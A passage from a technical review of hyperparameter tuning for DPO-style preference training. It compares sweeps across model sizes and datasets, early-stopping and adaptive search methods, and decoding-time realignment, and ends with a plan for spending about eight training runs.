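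For LN-DPO, the developers fixed the batch size at 128 and tried 16 hyperparameter combinations, then six more at higher β. The table shows the change in the average score relative to the SFT model.

| β | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +1.6 | no gain | no gain |
| 2.5 | 0.0 | +3.2 | no gain | no gain |
| 5 | no gain | +4.1 | +2.5 | no gain |
| 25 | 0.0 | +3.5 | +5.1 | +5.5 |
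| 50 | – | +2.6 | +3.8 | +4.4 |
| 100 | – | +1.5 | +2.5 | +3.2 |

The best LN-DPO run beat the best DPO run by 1.4 points after a much shorter search, so more tuning does not explain its lead. But half of the original 16 runs, including two that tied, did not improve on the SFT model. Nearly all of these combined a low β with a high learning rate or used a learning rate so low that the model hardly changed. All six later runs, which used a β of 50 or 100, improved on the SFT model by 1.5 to 4.4 points.

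The best learning rate rises with β, from 10⁻⁷ at β = 0.5 to at least 10⁻⁶ at β = 25. Tuning the two separately would therefore have been risky. Someone who fixed the learning rate at 10⁻⁷ and compared the original four values of β would have chosen β = 5, which gives a gain of 2.5 points at the next higher learning rate and none at the one after that. Keeping the two best values of β, as Pan and colleagues did, would have kept β = 25 in the search.

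As with SimPO's learning rate, tuning LN-DPO on chat alone would have been a mistake. The run with β = 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ had the highest AlpacaEval score in its table, 44.1% compared with 5.1% for the SFT model. But it scored 32.5% on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, compared with the SFT model's 54.1%. The run with the best average scored 30.2% on AlpacaEval but stayed within a point of the SFT model on BBH.

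With β at 25, LN-DPO was also robust to a change of learning rate on a newer checkpoint, an intermediate SFT version of Apertus 1.5 8B. When the developers tried 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the selected rate, two benchmark averages each changed by at most 0.1 points.

### Online DPO and a failure at 70B

Online DPO uses the same loss as ordinary DPO, but the model generates the responses during training and a judge model ranks them. The Apertus developers started from another SFT checkpoint, fixed β at 0.1 and tried three learning rates.

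| Learning rate | Online DPO | Online DPO after offline LN-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – | +4.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | +3.3 | +4.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +4.4 | +5.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | +3.2 | – |

Offline LN-DPO alone gained 3.7 points from the same checkpoint. Every online run improved the model, and a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the result by only 1.2 points. However, because of a coding error, the responses in this sweep all came from the initial model instead of the updated one, which made this test of DPO closer to offline training. The developers later fixed the error and kept the learning rate they had chosen.

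They then tried the best online setting, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.1, on the SFT version of Apertus 1.0 70B. The average answer shrank from 280 tokens to 160, the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3, and the maths score fell from 27.2 to 20.7. The overall average hid these losses, rising from 46.3 to 47.6 because safety, instruction following and agreement with the project's published charter of values improved.

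Lowering the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and raising β to 0.25 or 0.35 avoided it. Coding scores were 60.0 and 61.0 with these settings, and the overall average rose to about 49. Since both settings changed at once, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Model size is probably not the whole explanation. The original online setting badly damaged one 70B checkpoint, but the developers also used it on a 70B version of Apertus 1.5 that had already been through reinforcement learning, and its scores rose slightly, from 74.1 to 74.5 in coding and from 35.7 to 36.0 in maths.

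### A task where the settings hardly matter

At the other extreme, hyperparameters made little difference in the paraphrase-detection experiment in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, which trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Accuracy stayed between 89.69% and 89.75% when β changed from 0.1 to 0.5, and fell by 0.14 points when the learning rate rose from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A later run with the best settings from the sweep reached 90.05%, a bigger change than either of these. Because each configuration ran only once, the sweep can't reliably rank the settings, but it does show that none of them substantially reduced accuracy.

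The task itself goes a long way towards explaining this. The chosen response is the correct label and the rejected one is the wrong label, and no third response exists. If the correct label has probability p, the wrong one has 1 − p. The study's version of the DPO loss leaves out the reference policy, so at β = 1 it becomes

L = −log σ( log p − log(1 − p) ) = −log p

which is the ordinary supervised loss. Other values of β change how soon the push fades, but every one of them still rewards the model for the right answer. Consistent with this, DPO without any SFT stage reached 89.46%, close to the 89.87% of SFT alone.

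When a model writes whole answers, DPO can make both responses in a pair less probable. This can't happen in a classification task with two labels, because lowering the probability of one label raises that of the other. Length can't have any effect there either. The learning rates tested covered only a fourfold range, and the β values a fivefold range. Robustness on the classification task is therefore no evidence that DPO will be robust in open-ended writing.

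The same study also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. DPO raised the score for overlap with the original text by at most 0.3 points, about as much as the score varied between random samples. With 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts, the best checkpoint came before any useful training, so the choice of data could matter even where the gains were tiny.

### Are SimPO and LN-DPO safer?

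Ahrabian and colleagues recommended SimPO and LN-DPO because their scores fell less than DPO's when the hyperparameters moved away from their best settings. The later searches only partly support this advice.

LN-DPO's results depend on β. Ahrabian and colleagues found most of their best LN-DPO models at a β between 1.0 and 2.0. In the Apertus search, values of 0.5 and 2.5 gave no improvement at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and above, while values of 25 and above worked at every learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. LN-DPO normalises by response length, so its β must be divided by the number of tokens to compare it with DPO's. For responses of 250 to 500 tokens, an LN-DPO β of 25 acts like a DPO β of 0.05 to 0.1, the range that did best for plain DPO in the Apertus search. A β of 1.0 to 2.0 acts like 0.002 to 0.008, which is lower than any value in the DPO grid.

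DPO and LN-DPO may thus have similar safe regions, and which one looks fragile depends on the grid of settings tested. The 2024 study included many high values of β, which made DPO look worse, while the Apertus search included many low ones, which made LN-DPO look worse. LN-DPO's best result was higher than DPO's in both the Apertus search and the *Tulu 3* experiments, so the evidence that it performs better when well tuned is stronger than the evidence that it tolerates bad settings.

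The evidence for SimPO is mixed. Its top configurations at 8B scored similarly over a wide range of β, and fixing the ratio of γ to β reduced the coefficients to tune from two to one. But it did not clearly beat DPO on chat, did worse than DPO in mathematics after a longer search, and suffered more from a weak SFT stage. Learning rates may explain part of the disagreement between Gorbatovski and colleagues, who stopped at 10⁻⁶, and Ahrabian and colleagues, who went up to 2 × 10⁻⁵. DPO's best β at 8B was 0.003, which might well have caused a collapse at the higher rate.

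Neither of the later searches tests unfamiliar prompts separately. The closest evidence comes from the Apertus developers, who scored several kinds of DPO on benchmarks they had used during development and on six they had held out. Offline LN-DPO gained 2.6 points on the first set and 1.5 on the second, while online DPO gained 3.2 and 2.7. Running both in sequence gained 4.0 and 4.2, so the improvement was no smaller on the held-out benchmarks. The comparison did not include plain offline DPO, so it cannot show whether length normalisation helps or hurts on held-out benchmarks.

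## Whether a good setting carries over, and cheaper ways to find one

The searches above produced quite different values, even for the same method. Copying a published setting can replace a search only if the setting carries over to the new model or dataset. Mahadik and colleagues tested this for plain DPO in October 2026, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion.

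All eight models shared nine configurations, which paired learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The Qwen3 models had between one and nine more. Training lasted one epoch on the Dolci preference data, about 2,031 updates. Four chat benchmarks, graded by two LLM judges, measured answer quality. Seven static benchmarks, which need no judge, covered maths, science, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions. To combine benchmarks, Mahadik and colleagues converted each score into standard deviations from the average across configurations and averaged the results.

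Bad settings made the model much worse. For the 4B model, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart. A lead of d points on the Elo scale means a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the best would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model. If that figure is for the best configuration, the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and would win about a third of comparisons with it.

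### From one model size to another

On the chat benchmarks, the nine shared configurations ranked similarly on the 0.6B and 1.7B models, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Rankings were also similar across the 4B, 8B and 14B models (0.48 to 0.82). But all six correlations between a small model and a large one were negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that worked well on the small models tended to work badly on the large ones. Each configuration ran with only one training seed, which adds noise to the rankings, but noise alone would push the correlations towards zero and would be unlikely to make all six negative.

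The best setting can change abruptly with model size. Over all eleven benchmarks, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 was the best of the nine settings for both the 0.6B and 1.7B models. Its normalised regret was 0.997 for the 4B model, making it practically the worst, and 0.29 for the 8B model. For the 4B model, picking one of the nine at random would have been better on average than copying the best setting from the 1.7B model.

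The best learning rate tended to fall as model size increased. In the full grids it was 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.7B, 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 4B, 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 8B and 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 14B. But it was 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.6B, so model size doesn't reliably predict the best rate. The trend does suggest extending the search towards lower rates when moving to a larger model.

Rankings also failed to carry over between models of similar size. The correlation was −0.40 between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and −0.67 between Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

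These results are a problem for methods that tune on a small model to save compute. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning, ranking settings by training a small proxy model. The approach may work there, but for DPO the choice of proxy clearly matters. Very small models' answers are also hard to grade. The two judges' chat rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher for every Qwen3 model from 1.7B up, but at −0.27 for the 0.6B model. Proxies can fail at larger sizes too, as the Apertus developers found when they applied an 8B model's setting to a 70B model.

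### From one dataset to another

Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the nine configurations on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table shows the best setting on each dataset across all eleven benchmarks, and the regret from using that setting on the other dataset.

| Qwen3 model | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
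|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst of the nine settings on the other. Most of the best settings were at an edge of the grid, so the true optima may be further apart.

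The difference in the best learning rate may come mainly from the length of the runs rather than the content of the data. UltraFeedback has fewer than a quarter as many pairs as Dolci, so an epoch with the same batch size took 469 updates instead of 2,031. A shorter run needs a higher learning rate to move the model as far. At 8B and 14B, the learning rate times the number of updates is nearly the same for the best setting on each dataset (0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback). Run length doesn't explain the difference in β, or why the same learning rate worked best for the smallest model on both datasets. Training on 60,000 Dolci pairs would separate the effect of run length from that of content. Until someone does that, anyone copying a learning rate should also check how many updates the original run had.

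### From one measure to another

The best setting also depends on what the model is for. At 4B, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best results on the chat benchmarks, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best results on the static ones. At 8B and 14B, the best rates were 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the static benchmarks, a tenfold difference. At 4B and 8B, the best rate for chat was the lowest one tested, so an even lower one might have done better.

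The chat benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 for the Qwen3 models. The averages for the static benchmarks, which test very different skills, were between −0.10 and 0.27. Agreement among the chat benchmarks doesn't prove that they are right, since they all rely on the same judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of them was also an outlier. AlpacaEval's ranking correlated negatively with those of the other three, which had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with one another.

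Validation loss takes a few minutes to calculate and needs no judge, but choosing the configuration with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat, as mentioned earlier, 0.50 on the static benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. If scores are spread evenly between best and worst, a random choice has an expected regret of 0.5, so choosing by loss was no better than chance.

DPO losses are not comparable across values of β, which is part of the problem, so Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates separately at each β. The correlation between low loss and high benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. In an earlier set of runs, with a wider range of settings and differently trained SFT models, choosing the setting with the lowest loss worked better, with an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. The wider range probably included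 some very bad runs. Validation loss can help to avoid these, and their presence also lowers the regret of every other choice.

Zhang and Ranganath (*Preference learning made easy*, 2025) give a more basic reason for the mismatch. A win rate weights each response by how often the model writes it, while the DPO loss depends on a fixed pair of responses that the model may rarely write. They prove that DPO's objective can improve without the win rate improving, and recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026) also consider validation loss unreliable for deciding when to stop training.

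A small set of prompts can be enough to choose a checkpoint by win rate. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, a Mistral-7B checkpoint chosen by its win rate on 100 held-out prompts scored 29.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored 16.5%. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 5 points near a 50% win rate, so a set this small can identify bad checkpoints but not separate two good ones.

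### Stopping runs early

Borrowed settings are unreliable, but short runs on the target model work fairly well. After 600 updates, about 30% of training, the ranking over all eleven benchmarks had these correlations with the final ranking:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with final ranking | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

At 4B, the leader at this point also finished first. The chat rankings on UltraFeedback were about as predictable at 30% of training, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.85.

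Stopping much earlier is risky. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation was only 0.08 after 96 updates (20% of training) but 0.72 after 144. On Dolci, chat rankings for the 8B and 14B models were a poor guide after 200 updates. Even at 30% of training, a correlation of 0.63 leaves a real chance that the run that finishes best is not yet in the lead, so continuing several runs is safer than continuing only the top one.

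These figures come from checkpoints saved during full-length runs, in which the learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then fell steadily to the end. A run planned for only 600 updates would have a learning rate of zero by update 600, and its ranking might differ. To use this evidence, one should set the schedule for the full run, stop at 30%, and save the optimiser's state so that the best runs can continue.

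Early results are less useful for predicting results in a later stage of training. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) warns that results early in SFT may correlate only weakly with results after reinforcement learning.

### Searching adaptively

Random search ignores the results of earlier runs when it picks the next setting. Adaptive methods use them, and some also stop weak runs early. Mahadik and colleagues compared random search with four:

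- TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides finished runs into good and bad ones, and tries settings that are more typical of the good ones.
- CQR (conformalised quantile regression) predicts a range of likely scores for each untried setting, and uses these ranges to choose the next run.
- ASHA (asynchronous successive halving) starts many runs and stops roughly the weaker half at each of several checkpoints.
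- BOHB (Bayesian optimisation with Hyperband) stops weak runs in a similar way, but uses a model of the earlier results to propose new ones.

Mahadik and colleagues simulated the comparison rather than training more models. They fitted four kinds of interpolation to the Qwen3 results on Dolci and had each method search the resulting surfaces 25 times. The larger budget lasted as long as eight full runs, but two runs could proceed at once, so it allowed about 16 full runs in total. The smaller budget allowed about two.

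With the larger budget, CQR beat random search under all four interpolations, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on the combined chat score. BOHB gained 0.03 to 0.10, TPE 0.04 to 0.09 and ASHA 0.01 to 0.08, and not all of these gains were statistically clear. All these gains are small compared with that of random search itself, which finished about one standard deviation above the average configuration. Stopping early helped most with the largest model. Under one of the interpolations, ASHA gained 0.29 and BOHB 0.24 at 14B, while CQR gained 0.06.

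With the smaller budget, no method was detectably better than random search, because the time usually ran out before any of them had made an informed choice. A budget of eight full runs falls between the two that were simulated. CQR begins with five random runs, which would leave only three to choose adaptively. With that budget, stopping weak runs early probably matters more than the choice of search method.

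Standard methods that combine partial and full runs also performed poorly in the fine-tuning experiments of *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026). The paper attributes this to the statistical model these methods use to link partial results to final ones. Its searches also varied the mixture of training data, and longer training on an unsuitable mixture could make the results worse.

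### Choosing without prompts from the new domain

All of these methods need a score to optimise. If developers have a sample of the prompts that users will send, they can get this score without preference labels by having a judge compare the models' answers. Getting a score is harder when no such prompts exist yet.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem in image classification. They argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its hyperparameters without data from those domains. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods under three selection rules. The first rule picks the configuration that does best on held-out data from the training domains. The second, leave-one-domain-out, trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the one left out, and repeats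 for each domain. The third, the oracle, uses data from the test domain itself, which would not be available in practice.

The table shows the accuracy that ordinary training reaches on the new domain under each rule. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relation between images and labels changes across domains.

| Selection rule | Average over seven datasets (%) | Without Colored MNIST (%) |
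|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training domains | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 70.7 |

Choosing settings on familiar data scored only about 2 points lower than the oracle. Leave-one-domain-out did much worse, mostly because of Colored MNIST. Under any one rule, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, so earlier claims of progress may have depended heavily on how researchers chose the settings. The best scores in the 2024 comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues are oracle results in this sense.

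There seems to be no equivalent test for preference-training hyperparameters. The closest data come from the Reddit-to-news test by Karouzos and colleagues, which included six methods trained only on Reddit data. Choosing the method with the best Reddit score would have selected DPO for Llama, which was less than 2 points behind the best method on news, a regret of 0.07. For OLMo it would have selected ORPO, which was also the best on news. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two choices, both between methods with one setting each. Selecting by Reddit score could easily have gone wrong, since the best method on news with Llama was PPO, which had the lowest Reddit score of the six.

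*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a useful compromise in which one domain is reserved only for choosing between models. For preference training, this means collecting prompts from a source that is absent from the training data and resembles the expected use as closely as possible. This requires no extra training, whereas leave-one-domain-out with three equal sources needs three runs per configuration, each on two thirds of the data, which doubles the amount of training.

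### Changing β after training

Another way to save runs is to imitate a different β when the model generates text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. If π_β is the best policy for a given β, then the best policy for β/λ is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · [ π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]^λ

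Nobody can normalise this over all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The method runs both models and combines their logits:

new logits = λ · (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) · (SFT model's logits)

This gives the SFT model when λ = 0 and the trained model when λ = 1. Setting λ to 2 imitates training with half the β. If only two tokens are possible and training raised the first one's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, that probability becomes 0.88 with λ = 2 and 0.62 with λ = 0.5.

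Liu and colleagues compared this method with retraining on Reddit summaries. They trained a T5-Large model at β = 0.1 and used values of λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate β from 0.2 to 0.01. Win rates were generally close to those of models retrained at each β, and a β below 0.1 was better under both approaches. Running two models doubles the time and memory for generating text, so they suggest using the method to find promising values and then retraining only at those.

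That experiment used reinforcement learning, and the main text has no such comparison for DPO. The formula assumes that training has reached the optimum for its β, but a single epoch of DPO may not get there. As Kruzhilov showed, changing β in DPO can also change the speed of learning, so a model retrained at β/2 may differ from the one predicted by setting λ = 2. λ is safer to use as a test of whether the model should have moved further from the SFT model or stayed closer to it. If it should have moved further, a lower β or a higher learning rate might achieve that.

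Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, applied λ = 2 to four DPO models. These are win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |

Three of the four models improved by 8 to 12 points without further training, which is more than the differences between tuned pairwise methods in the previous section. Their original settings were probably too cautious, at least for this benchmark. The two larger models also gained 8 to 11 points on AlpacaEval 2. The paper gives identical AlpacaEval 2 scores for the two smaller models at λ = 2, which looks like a copying error, so the Arena-Hard results are more reliable for those models.

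Several methods avoid running two models permanently. Zhu and colleagues train a single model to reproduce the combined output, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* also suggests such distillation. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) instead adds α times the difference between the trained and SFT weights to the trained weights. Generation then takes no more compute than usual, but Liu and colleagues found that combining weights gave worse results than combining logits.

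### A plan for about eight full runs

The following plan is for DPO with AdamW on a model of about 8 billion parameters. It spends the training time of eight full runs on 14 configurations:

| Step | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|
| Train 12 configurations to 30% | 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 |
| Train 2 more, just beyond the best edge of the grid, to 30% | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Finish the best 4 of the 14 | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 |
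| Repeat the winner with a new seed | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 |

If the configurations were drawn at random, eight would have a 57% chance of including one from the top tenth, and 14 would have a 77% chance. The early ranking will sometimes discard the best configuration, so the real advantage is smaller.

Before training, the developers collect three sets of prompts. The first comes from the same source as the training data, and the second from a different source that resembles the expected use. The third comes from a third source, and they keep it for the end. About 300 prompts in each of the first two sets give a standard error of up to 3 points, which is small enough to eliminate weak configurations. The developers also choose a few static benchmarks for abilities the model must not lose, and score the SFT model on everything.

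The first 12 configurations combine learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷, 8 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. This range includes or comes close to the best settings that Mahadik and colleagues found at 8B on both datasets, and those from the Apertus search. If the leading configuration has the lowest or highest learning rate, the two extra configurations use learning rates beyond it. If it has the lowest or highest β, they use β values beyond it instead. If it is inside the grid, they use intermediate values around it.

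At 30% of the way through training, the developers drop any configuration that has clearly lowered a static benchmark score, then rank the rest by their average win rate over the first two sets of prompts. They use validation loss only to spot failed runs. The four best configurations train to the end, with checkpoints saved in case one peaks early. If two finalists' win rates are too close to tell apart, the safer choice is the one whose static benchmark scores have fallen less.

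Before the last run, it helps to generate answers from the finalists with λ at 0.5, 1.5 and 2, which needs no training. If higher values clearly help most of them, the settings were too cautious, and a run with a higher learning rate or lower β will probably be more useful than a repeat. If λ = 0.5 is better, the last run should use a lower learning rate or higher β. Otherwise, repeating the winning setting with a new seed shows how much of its lead was due to the seed.

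In Mahadik and colleagues' 8B runs, evaluation took about 3 GPU-hours per checkpoint for all eleven benchmarks and both judges, so evaluating 19 checkpoints would add roughly half the compute of a training run.

The same budget works for LN-DPO or SimPO, but with different ranges. In the Apertus search, LN-DPO did best at a β of about 25. For SimPO, fixing the ratio of γ to β leaves two settings to search, as with DPO. Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, so nobody knows how well rankings at 30% predict the final ones for LN-DPO or SimPO. It would therefore be prudent to keep five or six finalists for these methods instead of four.

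The third set of prompts is for a single comparison of the final model with the SFT model. If the final model doesn't win, the developers should keep the SFT model or collect preference data closer to the prompts they expect.
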